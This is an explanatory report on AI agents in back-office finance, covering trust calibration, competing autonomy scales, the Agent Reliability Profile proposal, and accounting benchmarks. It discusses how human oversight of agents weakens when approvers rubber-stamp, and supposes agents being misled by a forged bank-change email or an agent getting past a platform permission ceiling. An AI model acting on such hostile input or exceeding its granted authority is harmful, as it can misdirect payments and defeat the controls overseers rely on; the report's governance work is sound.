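# How far to trust AI agents in back-office finance, and how much autonomy to give them

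## What do AI agents do in back-office finance, and what does trusting one mean?

Back-office finance is the work of recording, checking and settling an organisation's transactions. It includes paying suppliers, collecting from customers, reconciling accounts, closing the books each month, reporting results and running compliance checks. Companies have automated parts of this work for decades with software that follows fixed rules, and more recently they have begun to add AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) that carries out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by the fact that an agent's tool calls can change something in the world. In finance, they may change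 a ledger entry or a supplier's bank details, or make a payment.

Sellers use "agent" more loosely. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan for the research centre FinRegLab, found people applying the word to systems that give advice but cannot act on it. It distinguishes agents from predictive models, which produce outputs such as fraud scores, and from "copilots", which draft text or code and leave the final action to an employee. The distinction matters for trust because a bad draft does harm only if somebody uses it, while an agent can send a bad payment before anybody checks it.

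### One invoice, from receipt to ledger

A hypothetical manufacturer uses an AI agent in accounts payable, the part of finance that deals with what a company owes its suppliers. The agent handles 10,000 invoices a month averaging $4,000 each, which totals $40 million a month, or $480 million a year.

One of those invoices, $4,000 for 100 pump parts, arrives by email as a PDF. A person or a piece of software captures the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the bank details. The next step, matching, is to check that the company ordered these parts at this price and that they arrived. Coding then assigns the cost to an account and a department. A manager with authority over that budget approves the invoice, and the company posts it to the ledger as $4,000 of stock or expense and a $4,000 debt to the supplier. When the debt is due, a payment run groups it with others in a batch,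 and an authorised person releases the batch to the bank. A second ledger entry clears the debt and reduces cash. At the end of the month, a reconciliation compares the ledger with the bank statement to confirm that the money left once, in the right amount.

Fixed rules can do most of this if all 100 parts arrived together. But suppose the supplier sent 60 on Monday and 40 on Thursday, and the warehouse logged the second delivery under a mistyped order number.

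| Step | Fixed rule | Drafting assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Reads known positions on a known layout | Proposes values for a clerk to confirm | Reads an unfamiliar layout, looks up the supplier and fills in the record |
| Matching | Finds 60 parts against 100 and puts the invoice in a queue | Summarises the mismatch and drafts a query to the warehouse | Searches the warehouse log, finds the other 40 parts and links them to the order |
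| Coding and posting | Applies the supplier's default account | Suggests an account, with a reason | Picks an account from past invoices and company policy, then posts the entry |
| Approval | Sends amounts above a limit to a named manager | Writes the manager a summary | Routes the invoice and sends reminders, or approves it if the company allows that |
| Payment | Schedules approved invoices by due date | Drafts a payment list for a clerk | Builds the batch and, with permission, releases it |

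AI agents are useful mainly for invoices that rules can't fully process. Brex, which sells invoice automation software, says in its *Enterprise invoice automation guide for finance leaders* (2026) that problems occur at the handoffs between stages, where messy invoices drop into manual queues. Marco Argenti, chief information officer at Goldman Sachs, makes a similar point in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. He says good rules automate a high percentage of the work, but a bank may process hundreds of millions of transactions a day, so even 1% that fit no rule keep many people busy. Tipalti, another vendor, advertises an agent that uses supplier history, ledger data and company policy, where older automation relied on predefined rules.

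That flexibility makes errors harder to notice. When a rule cannot match an invoice, the invoice stays in a queue where people can see it. An agent that links the wrong delivery to the order leaves a complete record that looks like a correct match, so nobody has a reason to open it.

The actions in the table also differ in how hard they are to undo, so it helps to sort them into action classes on that basis. Reading a file changes nothing, and a clerk can delete a draft. A wrong posting leaves the accounts wrong until somebody makes a correcting entry. A released payment may be impossible to recover. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must act, approve or be told. There are several competing scales for it.

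### Other uses, and what firms have deployed

Back-office finance also includes work other than processing invoices. Cash application means matching payments received from customers to the invoices they meant to pay. Indranil Bandyopadhyay of the research firm Forrester told American Banker that reconciliation in a bank means comparing internal ledgers with counterparties' confirmations and outside bank statements. The monthly close gathers late costs and corrections into final figures. Oracle offers an agent that creates adjustment journals, the ledger entries that make these corrections. For expense claims, Coupa (2026), which sells spending-management software, has an agent that splits hotel bills into room, tax and meals. Alert triage means sorting the warnings that compliance systems produce. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts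 with a written rationale and passes any alert involving a restricted security or an unknown pattern to a person.

BNY, the New York custody bank, has one of the better-documented deployments. It calls its systems "digital employees", a term that Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) explains as a bundle of agents with its own login and email address. BNY had more than 100 of them in October 2025. By February 2026 it had 134, alongside roughly 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026).

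Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* describes BNY's first AI agent for payments, which has a very small job. It reads the supplier's address on a cross-border payment, calls a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment to a human reviewer. BNY had previously tried scripted bots for these corrections, but they needed instructions for every screen, and maintaining them took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs. With the new system, validations that took five or six minutes take under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud services and AI tools, so this is a supplier's account of its own customer, and it includes speeds and volumes but no error rate.

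Coupa's payment agent works a step closer to payment. Coupa announced on August 20, 2026 that the agent had "autonomously" run 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production. That averages about $8,400 a payment, roughly double the invented manufacturer's invoice. CFOtech attributes the figures to a single customer. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* points out that a human or a separate system must approve the payments before the money moves. Those two safeguards are not equivalent, because a system could release every batch under a limit without human review. Coupa published no count of wrong or duplicate payments, so the announcement is evidence that a company will let an agent assemble $20 million of payments, but little evidence of how well the agent did it.

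Goldman Sachs is at an earlier stage. It has worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on agents for trade accounting and client onboarding. AI News' *Goldman Sachs tests autonomous AI agents for process-heavy work* (February 2026) described this work as testing. Many firms seem to be in a similar position. The Paypers' *Basware launches AI agents for autonomous invoice processing* reports on a survey of 200 finance leaders commissioned by Basware, an invoice-software company. In it, 61% had deployed agents primarily as an experiment, and one in four admitted to limited understanding of what an agent looks like in practice.

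### The controls an agent enters

Finance departments rely on internal controls rather than on the honesty and care of individual clerks. These controls are procedures that prevent or detect errors and fraud in a company's records and payments. Examples include the three-way comparison of order, delivery and invoice, and the monthly bank reconciliation.

Agents disturb segregation of duties more than any other control. Under this rule, no one party may start, approve and record the same transaction. A clerk who can both add a supplier and approve its invoices can invent a supplier and pay himself, but if two people hold those powers, the theft needs both of them. The rule also catches honest mistakes, because a second person with no stake in the first person's work checks the transaction. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company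 that gives an AI system access to email, procurement, the ledger and payments together can combine in one identity the powers that decades of such controls kept separate.

This can go wrong even if the agent has no dishonest motive. Suppose a forged email tells the manufacturer that its pump supplier has changed banks. In the old process, a clerk updates the supplier file, a manager approves the invoice and a treasurer releases the payment, and any of them might phone the supplier to check. If one agent does all these steps, misreading the email once is enough for the payment to go through. Splitting the steps between two agents that use the same model may not help much, because both may misread the email in the same way. Separate logins, like the ones BNY issues, at least let a firm restrict each system's permissions and trace what it did.

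Controls do not have to stop every error. Accountants care most about material errors, which could reasonably change a decision by someone who relies on the accounts, such as a lender or an investor. Auditors often set the threshold by starting from about 5% of pre-tax profit and adjusting for circumstances. If the manufacturer earns $50 million before tax, the starting point is $2.5 million, far more than one wrong $4,000 invoice. But an agent that gets 1% of its invoices wrong gets 100 wrong each month, with a total face value of $400,000, or $4.8 million over a year. Clerks make mistakes too, but different clerks make different mistakes, and some cancel out. An agent that misreads one policy may repeat the mistake on every invoice the policy covers, always in the same direction.

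The face value of an agent's errors overstates the cash at risk. Coding a repair as new equipment distorts profit but loses no cash, and an honest supplier will usually refund a duplicate payment. Money sent to a fraudster is harder to recover.

Large companies, particularly banks, divide responsibility for this among three "lines". The first is the business itself, where the accounts-payable manager runs the process, owns its risks and fixes its errors. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which set limits and challenge the manager's judgement, for instance by refusing to let the agent change bank details. The third is internal audit, which is independent of the other two, tests whether the controls work as they claim, and reports to the board or its audit committee. The arrangement depends on each group staying independent, because a risk team that configures the agent can no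 longer judge that configuration impartially.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Research on trust in machines is older than language models, and much of it concerns pilots, plant operators and others who supervise automatic equipment. The standard reference is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations that involve uncertainty and vulnerability, and later experimental work such as *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* still uses this definition. "Agent" here covers any automated system or another person.

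Trust, under that definition, is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. A clerk may distrust the agent and still approve its work because 300 invoices are waiting. Trust also requires vulnerability. A controller (the head of a company's accounting) who recomputes every entry is not vulnerable to the agent's mistakes, but also saves no work. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when complexity and unanticipated situations make it impractical to understand the automation completely. Most finance teams are in much the same position with a language model.

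An earlier proposal by Lee and Moray, summarised in *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, bases trust on performance, process and purpose. For the manufacturer's agent, performance is its record on past invoices. Process is how it arrives at an answer, including whether it checked the delivery log or just copied last month's coding. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A product tuned to clear queues quickly may be a poor choice for stopping doubtful payments.

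How much a person trusts a system can differ from how trustworthy it is. Wischnewski et al. (2023) call trust calibrated when the trustworthiness users perceive matches the system's actual trustworthiness. *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance* (Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral, 2026), a review of 114 publications, defines calibration similarly and adds that people may be trusting a model, its vendor, the institution that deploys it or the whole arrangement. For example, a controller may have good reason to trust a well-known model but no reason to trust the permissions a contractor set up around it last week.

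*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that because calibration is defined in relation to what the system can actually do, assessing it directly means comparing people's trust with independent evidence of performance. A team's comfort with its agent doesn't show how well the agent performs.

People can rely on an agent more than its reliability warrants (overtrust) or less (undertrust). Lee and See call the resulting failures misuse and disuse, respectively, and caution that reliance is usually a matter of degree. For example, a reviewer can check every invoice, one in ten, or none.

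BNY is an example of undertrust. According to Microsoft, the team behind the payments system noticed that reviewers were sending back some correct responses out of habits from the old way of working. The team responded with coaching, recalibration and retraining. Microsoft does not say how many responses were returned, but each return meant a second round of work on a payment that was already correct.

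The best-known case of overtrust in finance involves conventional accounting software, not an AI agent. The UK Post Office ran its branches on a system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office assumed the figure was correct and demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. It prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters. In 2019 the High Court in London found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could produce such shortfalls. Managers had treated ledger balances as proof against sub-postmasters without adequate evidence of how often the ledger was wrong.

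The right amount of trust can also vary within one agent's workload. Suppose 9,000 of the manufacturer's monthly invoices have a purchase order and the agent processes 99.5% of them correctly, while the other 1,000 have none and it processes 90% correctly. It makes 45 errors in the first group and 100 in the second, for an overall accuracy of about 98.6%. A controller who assumes 98.6% accuracy for every invoice trusts the agent slightly too little on invoices with purchase orders and far too much on those without, which account for more than two-thirds of the errors.

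## How are levels of autonomy defined?

The same level of autonomy can mean different things on different published scales. An AI agent at level 4 on one scale stops for approval before it does anything consequential, while an agent at level 4 on two others acts without asking, within limits that people set beforehand. Many of these scales are modeled on the one for cars from the engineering body SAE International, which grades cars by how much of the driving they do. Some scales for AI agents measure how much is left for the user to do, and others measure how much authority the company has granted. The most detailed proposal also covers the kinds of action an agent can take and how hard they are to undo.

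### The role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They describe five roles for the user:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps. A clerk opens an invoice and asks the agent to find the matching order.
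- **Collaborator (level 2).** Both plan and both do some of the work. The clerk can edit what the agent has done or take over at any point.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for direction. The clerk might explain how the company treats split deliveries, but may have no way to take over directly.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent involves the user only if it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
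- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and has no other control.

Their main claim is that developers choose the level of autonomy, whatever the agent's ability. They illustrate this by describing one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request, changing only the points at which it stops for the user. A very capable agent can therefore run at level 1, and a weak one can run alone on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to carry out intended actions and depends on the agent's tools. An agent that works unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

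*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it a property of the system. The design definition is more useful for a finance department, because a controller can change an approval setting but not the model's capabilities.

The scale does not show whether the user overseeing an agent is a person, which matters for internal control. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as anyone or anything that issues the request, including another AI agent. A payment agent whose approver is a second agent would therefore still be at level 4, even though no person had looked at the payment.

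They also propose a way to test an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The resulting level depends heavily on that threshold. The manufacturer's invoice agent, which gets about 98.6% of invoices right, would count as level 5 with a threshold of 98% but would need help to pass one of 99%. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may run. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, tools or environment.

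Level 4 is the natural choice for payments, but the authors leave two problems with it unsolved. The first is that an agent may not be able to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Companies can partly solve this by listing those actions in advance, such as every change to a supplier's bank details. The second, harder problem is that approvers may stop paying attention. The authors point out that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent.

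### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil. They object that the five user roles give a company no procedure for assessing an agent's ability or the consequences of giving it a particular level of autonomy, so they use two scales instead.

| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what the company allows |
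|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called | Runs single tasks on a person's command ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommends, while people carry out every action ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that a person defines | Carries out multi-step work under supervision ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps ("mind on") |
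| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | Makes decisions alone under policies set in advance ("mind off") |

An agent's capability, rated C1 to C5, limits its permission level, A1 to A5, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers then assess the risk at a given permission level and choose a lower one if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system. Employers already treat people this way. An accountant may be competent to approve a $50,000 invoice and still need a manager's signature.

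The authors give two examples from their own company. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate it C4 because it can work from an open-ended goal, but the company runs it at A3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. The authors rate it C3, and the company allows it only to advise, at A2. The data system gets more autonomy largely because staff can check its output against an independent record and reverse its repairs, whereas installing wrongly sized equipment down a well can't be undone.

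Both tests also work for invoices. A clerk can check an invoice match against the order and the warehouse log and correct a bad posting, but a payment to a fraudster's account fails the second test. Still, these are engineers describing their own employer's systems. They give no error rates for either system and defer the question of how judgements about levels vary across applications.

An agent's permissions may also need to change even if the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's authority should shrink when the evidence supporting it no longer applies, and that software should check the current authority at the moment of action. Suppose the manufacturer queues a $30,000 payment on Monday, then cuts the agent's limit to $10,000 on Tuesday after finding duplicates. Under this proposal,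 Monday's authorisation would no longer be enough to release the payment. Shajari tested the idea only in simulated trading.

### More authority needs more evidence

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) defines four levels of autonomy: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In anti-money-laundering work, an agent at the first level retrieves evidence about an alert, and at the second it recommends what to do with the alert. At the third level, the agent closes the alert or escalates it to a person, with approval. At the fourth, it monitors and acts by itself.

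The same model could do the work at all four steps, but the institution must keep more evidence at each higher step to justify the result later. Han defines a "Verifiability Gap" as the verification that the agent's authority requires minus the verification that the retained evidence can provide, or zero if the evidence is sufficient. If the manufacturer's agent only finds a delivery record, the clerk who approves the invoice can explain the decision. If the agent approves the invoice, the company may have to show months later which record and policy the agent used, and which version of the model was running. An agent may therefore be good enough for the next step even though the company's audit trail (the record from which an outsider can reconstruct the agent's actions) is inadequate for it.

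### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues argue that nobody can judge an agent's reliability from its autonomy level alone. Mike Hsu, the lead author, previously led a US bank regulator as acting Comptroller of the Currency and now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Their September 2026 paper is a draft circulated for comment, so its categories may change.

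One proposal is to write an Agent Reliability Profile for each deployed agent. The Profile covers a particular model version, its tools, logins and settings, and a named owner who is accountable for what the agent does. It sets out the claim that this deployment works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, in a stated operating domain, for stated classes of action and under stated controls. The claim can be tested and found false on any of these four axes.

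**Autonomy tier.** The tier depends on what the agent does and on who takes over if it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to, since a person is already doing it |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each on a person's command | The person, who is in charge throughout |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task, with a person approving every material action | The person, who is involved throughout |
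| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after the agent asks |
| T4 | Acts within limits without approval, while software blocks anything outside them | The system, which goes into a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |

If nobody has specified a deployment's limits or fallback, it gets the label U, for unprofiled, and the firm must fix it, suspend it or formally accept the risk. The Profile also records six modifiers, including the sensitivity of the data and the number of people the agent affects. A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. According to the paper, a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person.

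The tier depends on what people actually do, so a setting that requires human approval is not enough to make a deployment T2. The approval log has to show reviewers taking time over proposals and sometimes editing or refusing them. If it consistently shows them approving by habit without a real check, the deployment is reclassified as T3, because in practice the agent is handling the whole task by itself.

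The manufacturer's 10,000 invoices a month come to about 480 each working day. Checking each one for two minutes would take 16 hours, or two people working full time. If the log shows one reviewer clearing the day's queue in half an hour, the reviewer spent under four seconds on each invoice, which isn't long enough to compare it with an order and a delivery record. The firm can also plant incorrect proposals, block them from taking effect, and measure the reviewer's catch rate, the share of these errors the reviewer finds.

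An agent reclassified as T3 may be worse than one designed for T3. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, which stops the work at a fixed step every time, from escalation, which happens when the agent judges that it needs help. T2 relies on checkpoints, while T3 relies more on escalation. An agent whose developers expected a person to check everything may have no good rules for when to ask for help, so once the person stops checking, neither safeguard works. Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled which log patterns prove careful review. Without agreed thresholds, two firms could assign different tiers based on similar logs.

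The **operating domain** is the setting in which the claim holds: the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The draft lists 52 possible use cases in finance, including payment exceptions and the financial close but not accounts payable. The manufacturer might limit its claim to domestic invoices with a purchase order. If a foreign invoice arrived without a purchase order, the agent should recognise that the case is outside its domain and stop, refuse or escalate.

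**Action classes.** The draft ranks twelve classes by reversibility and consequence. The middle column below applies them to the manufacturer.

| Class | Possible example in accounts payable | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up an order | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Compare an invoice with a delivery | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft | Write a query for a clerk to send | Fully reversible |
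| A4 Recommend or route | Send an invoice to the budget holder | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a note to the invoice record | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Post the invoice to the ledger | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Email the supplier | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a hold on a payment | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release the payment batch | Irreversible |
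| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a tax return | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Change who can release payments | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent and give it a login | Multiplies what the agent can do |

A Profile lists permitted and prohibited classes. If several agents work together, the Profile must cover what they can do jointly, since one could find an invoice, another build the payment and a third submit it.

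Some finance actions are hard to classify. Changing a supplier's bank details looks like an ordinary internal update, which would make it A5. The old details are easy to restore, but any payment sent in the meantime may be lost. A firm that treats the change as A5 could give an agent considerable control over where money goes without permitting it to move funds. The authors expect borderline cases like this to take up committee time.

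The **control envelope** is the set of safeguards around the agent. The draft lists 55 of them in six layers. The model might have to flag irreversible actions before attempting them. Its tools might cap the value of each payment, and the surrounding software might require approval and log every step. Other layers isolate the agent from systems it doesn't need, restrict what agents may pass to each other, and govern any platform where staff build agents. The Profile records which controls the firm chose and whether they work, but doesn't prescribe which ones to use.

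#### Assurance and expiry

A Profile also has a level that shows how strong its evidence is. At Level 1, the firm bases the claim on its own documents and settings, without running tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests. Suppose a policy gives the agent read-only access, but the agent's login can also change records. A Level 1 Profile records the conflict, and Level 2 testing shows what the agent can actually do. The tests include pass-or-fail conditions called floors, and failing one blocks the Profile, however good the agent's average results are.

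Each of the four axes gets its own assurance level, and the headline level is the lowest of them:

*headline level = min(tier, domain, actions, controls)*

The headline level is the level of the weakest part. For example, if an outside assessor has verified the manufacturer's controls (3) and the firm has tested the domain and actions itself (2), but the firm has only asserted that its reviewers check invoices properly (1), the headline level is 1. An average would give 2 and hide the weakest part. A firm can separately have its agent benchmarked in a shared test environment, which allows comparison with other firms but doesn't raise the headline level.

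Profiles expire after a set period, one month in both of the draft's full examples. Certain changes ordinarily void them sooner:

- a move into a new operating domain
- a new class of action with more serious consequences
- the removal of a critical control
- new access
- new ways for agents to delegate to each other
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the firm tested

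The draft describes a bank's T2 payment-exceptions agent, which may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but may not move funds or contact customers. When the vendor ships a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent.

Banks that let staff build their own agents have a larger version of this problem. BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. The paper proposes giving such a platform its own Profile, with a ceiling on what any agent there can do. If one agent got past the ceiling, the Profiles of all agents on the platform would be void.

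The proposal is more complete than the other scales, but little practical evidence supports it so far. A test of whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same way is still only planned. The proposal acknowledges that firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and that Levels 1 and 2 rely on self-assessment.

### One invoice agent on four scales

The manufacturer could set up its accounts-payable agent in at least four ways. None of the frameworks classifies this exact case, so where the agent falls on each scale is a matter of judgement.

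| Setup | User's role | Permission | Han's four steps | Profile tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests matches and account codes, and a clerk enters everything | Operator (1) | A2 | Recommend | T0 |
| Processes invoices, but a person approves every posting and payment | Approver (4) | A3 | Act with approval | T2 |
| Posts clear matches alone and asks about doubtful ones, and a person releases payments | Approver (4) | A3 | Autonomous for postings, with approval for payments | T3 |
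| Posts and pays within hard limits, and a person hears afterwards | Observer (5) | A4 | Act autonomously | T4 |

The scales differ most on the two middle setups. The user-role scale calls the person an approver in both. A3 also covers both, because Zheng and colleagues require approval, reversible actions or some other way to limit the damage. The Profile tiers separate a person who checks every posting (T2) from one who sees only the cases the agent chooses to send (T3). That difference matters because an agent that confidently links the wrong delivery to an order won't send that case for review. Han's steps also separate the two setups and, unlike a single number, show that the agent can have different authority for postings and payments.

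Even similar terms can mislead. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks from agents that handle money, has a "supervised" level at which the agent executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits and people approve only the exceptions. Many finance managers would assume "supervised" meant that a person approves each payment. The top level also varies between scales. Feng and colleagues let the observer only switch the agent off, while Safin and Balta's adaptation of their scale lets the observer intervene.

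Researchers also disagree about whether autonomy requires capability. Zheng and colleagues would cap a simple pattern-recognition model at A1, where it runs only on a person's command. Hsu and colleagues give an example of T4 in card-fraud screening, where a model approves or declines payments within milliseconds under preset rules. The Profile seems to handle this case better, because a narrow system can safely act alone if its limits hold, and a more capable agent with broad access may do much more damage.

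### Why a read-only agent can be less risky

Hsu and colleagues compare a fully autonomous agent that can only read with a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The read-only agent has more autonomy, but they rate it as less risky when considering only the actions involved. Its mistakes change no records, whereas a careless click on a bad draft sends money that the company may never recover.

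Suppose the manufacturer uses one agent to search 10,000 invoices for duplicates and another to draft 10,000 payments of $4,000 each, and both agents get 1% wrong. If the first agent's errors are all false alarms and a clerk spends five minutes on each, clearing them takes about eight hours. The second agent drafts 100 wrong payments. If the approver catches half, the other 50 still go out, worth $200,000 in total.

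Safin and Balta likewise consider a read-only monitor with high autonomy viable, even under strict compliance rules. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a manager's approval makes a wire no easier to recover. They also favour powerful tools that act only when a person triggers each step. This preference does not clearly extend to the wire copilot, because a treasurer who starts a payment already knows why it is due, but one who clicks on an agent's draft may know only what the agent has put on the screen. The click adds protection only if the treasurer checks the draft against another source.

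Read-only access still carries risks. The Profile lists data sensitivity beside the tier because an agent may be able to read payroll records and suppliers' bank details. The reversibility ranking leaves out leaks and theft through security flaws. People also act on what the agent reports. If the manufacturer's clerks stop looking for duplicates because the agent does it, and the agent misses ten a month, the company pays $40,000 it doesn't owe, even though the agent made no payments itself.

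## How reliable are AI agents at finance work?

The invented manufacturer's agent gets about 1% of its invoices wrong, but public tests don't support a single error rate for real agents. In tests from 2026, models classified simple transactions correctly more than 90% of the time. On realistic month-end work, the most consistent model got only 2.6% of tasks entirely right in all eight attempts. The results differ partly because the tasks differ and partly because each test counts success differently.

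### Bookkeeping and the monthly close

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this work. It gave nine models 160 tasks at ten invented companies, each with an accounting system and spreadsheets, PDFs and other files. The tasks include reconciling two records, posting transactions, explaining differences from budget and building schedules that spread costs over the right months. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and did not explain methods that a competent accountant would know. For each task, the agent has to find the files it needs, 7.5 on average.

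The experts also wrote about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task. A separate language model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of a panel of experts on 97.1% of criteria. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, at 56.4%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 52.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 51.5%. These scores give credit for partly correct answers, which may be of little use to a controller who needs a finished reconciliation. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any run.

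In one published example, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense. Under the firm's rules, the money was an advance on a client's behalf and belonged on the balance sheet. Muse Spark had to reconcile the list of client advances with the general ledger. Both showed zero, so it reported that they agreed and the ledger needed no adjustment. But neither record included the $23,500. Muse Spark had retrieved the bills but hadn't opened the document that settled how to treat them, and it met 11 of the 24 criteria.

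More often, the agents found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. The researchers classified 74 failures from the three best models and attributed between 59% and 79% of each model's failures to reasoning. None came from misusing a tool. Agents often calculated an intermediate figure correctly but later applied the wrong basis to it. Changing the software that runs the model as an agent raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. That comparison left out the specialised instructions that a commercial product might add, so products built on the same model may still perform differently.

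The budget mattered more for some models than for others. Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a spending cap of $1 a task and 55.2% with a cap of $50, where it spent about $32 a run. Muse Spark came within four points of the higher score for about $5. A company that tests an expensive configuration and then deploys a cheaper one may get a much less reliable agent.

Mercor and Ramp, which built this benchmark, both have a commercial interest, since Mercor evaluates AI models and Ramp has its own accounting agent. They also kept the invented companies on whose tasks three leading models had done badly, which makes the test harder than a department's usual mix of work. So a score of 56.4% doesn't mean an agent would get 44% of ordinary invoices wrong. Mercor's public leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, now lists 100 tasks instead of 160, so its scores may not be comparable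 with those in the paper.

Agents do much better on shorter tasks. DualEntry, an accounting-software company, runs a 101-question test covering classification, journal entries, payables, receivables, reconciliation, reporting, the close and general knowledge. Grok 4.5 led 42 models with 84.2% in August 2026, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*. The best of 19 models in an earlier round scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. By comparison, Grok 4.5 met 40.8% of the criteria in APEX-Accounting.

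DualEntry's overall scores also average over easy and hard work. ERP News reported that models in the April 2026 round exceeded 90% on classification and journal entries but did much worse on the month-end close. *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, from another vendor, Digits, reports that leading models beat outsourced accountants at classifying 2,000 transactions. Both vendors sell products that compete with general-purpose models, and Digits says its own product has led all its benchmarks. Still, the vendors' results are compatible with the independent ones, because choosing an account for a transaction is a much smaller job than finding out which transactions are missing.

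*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a university-built test, gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, and required them to write journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and produce a balance sheet. No model got more than 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. The researchers then added up the models' entries with a ledger program built for the benchmark. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the correct balance sheet 47.3% of the time, but the balance sheet the model reported was correct only 6.7% of the time.

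A company can avoid much of that second problem by having the ledger calculate the totals. When the researchers' software showed a model where its totals disagreed with its entries and allowed one revision, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families. Bad citations were harder to fix. In tests on Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, and stronger instructions about citation barely helped. An auditor tracing such an entry would reach the wrong invoice, though the entry itself may be correct. The six models were older or cheaper than the current leaders, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the scores.

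The work seems no easier with real company files. *Finch* tests agents on 172 workflows drawn from the emails and spreadsheets of Enron and other financial institutions. The top score was 38.4% of workflows, by GPT 5.1 Pro, according to Paper Notes' summary of *Finch*. Several newer models have since overtaken GPT 5.1 Pro.

### Financial analysis

Vals AI, a model-testing company, runs one of the longest-running tests of finance agents. The agents do the work of junior analysts, answering questions using public company filings. This is further from back-office work than closing the books is, and the agents don't change any records. OpenAI's o3 had the top score in an early round, 48.3%, according to The Decoder. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 64.37% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*.

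The next version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, has harder questions and stricter marking, so its nearly unchanged top score understates progress. In the results of October 29, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 65.40%. Opus 4.7, the earlier leader, gets 51.51%, almost 14 points behind. Vals has already replaced this version with v2.1.

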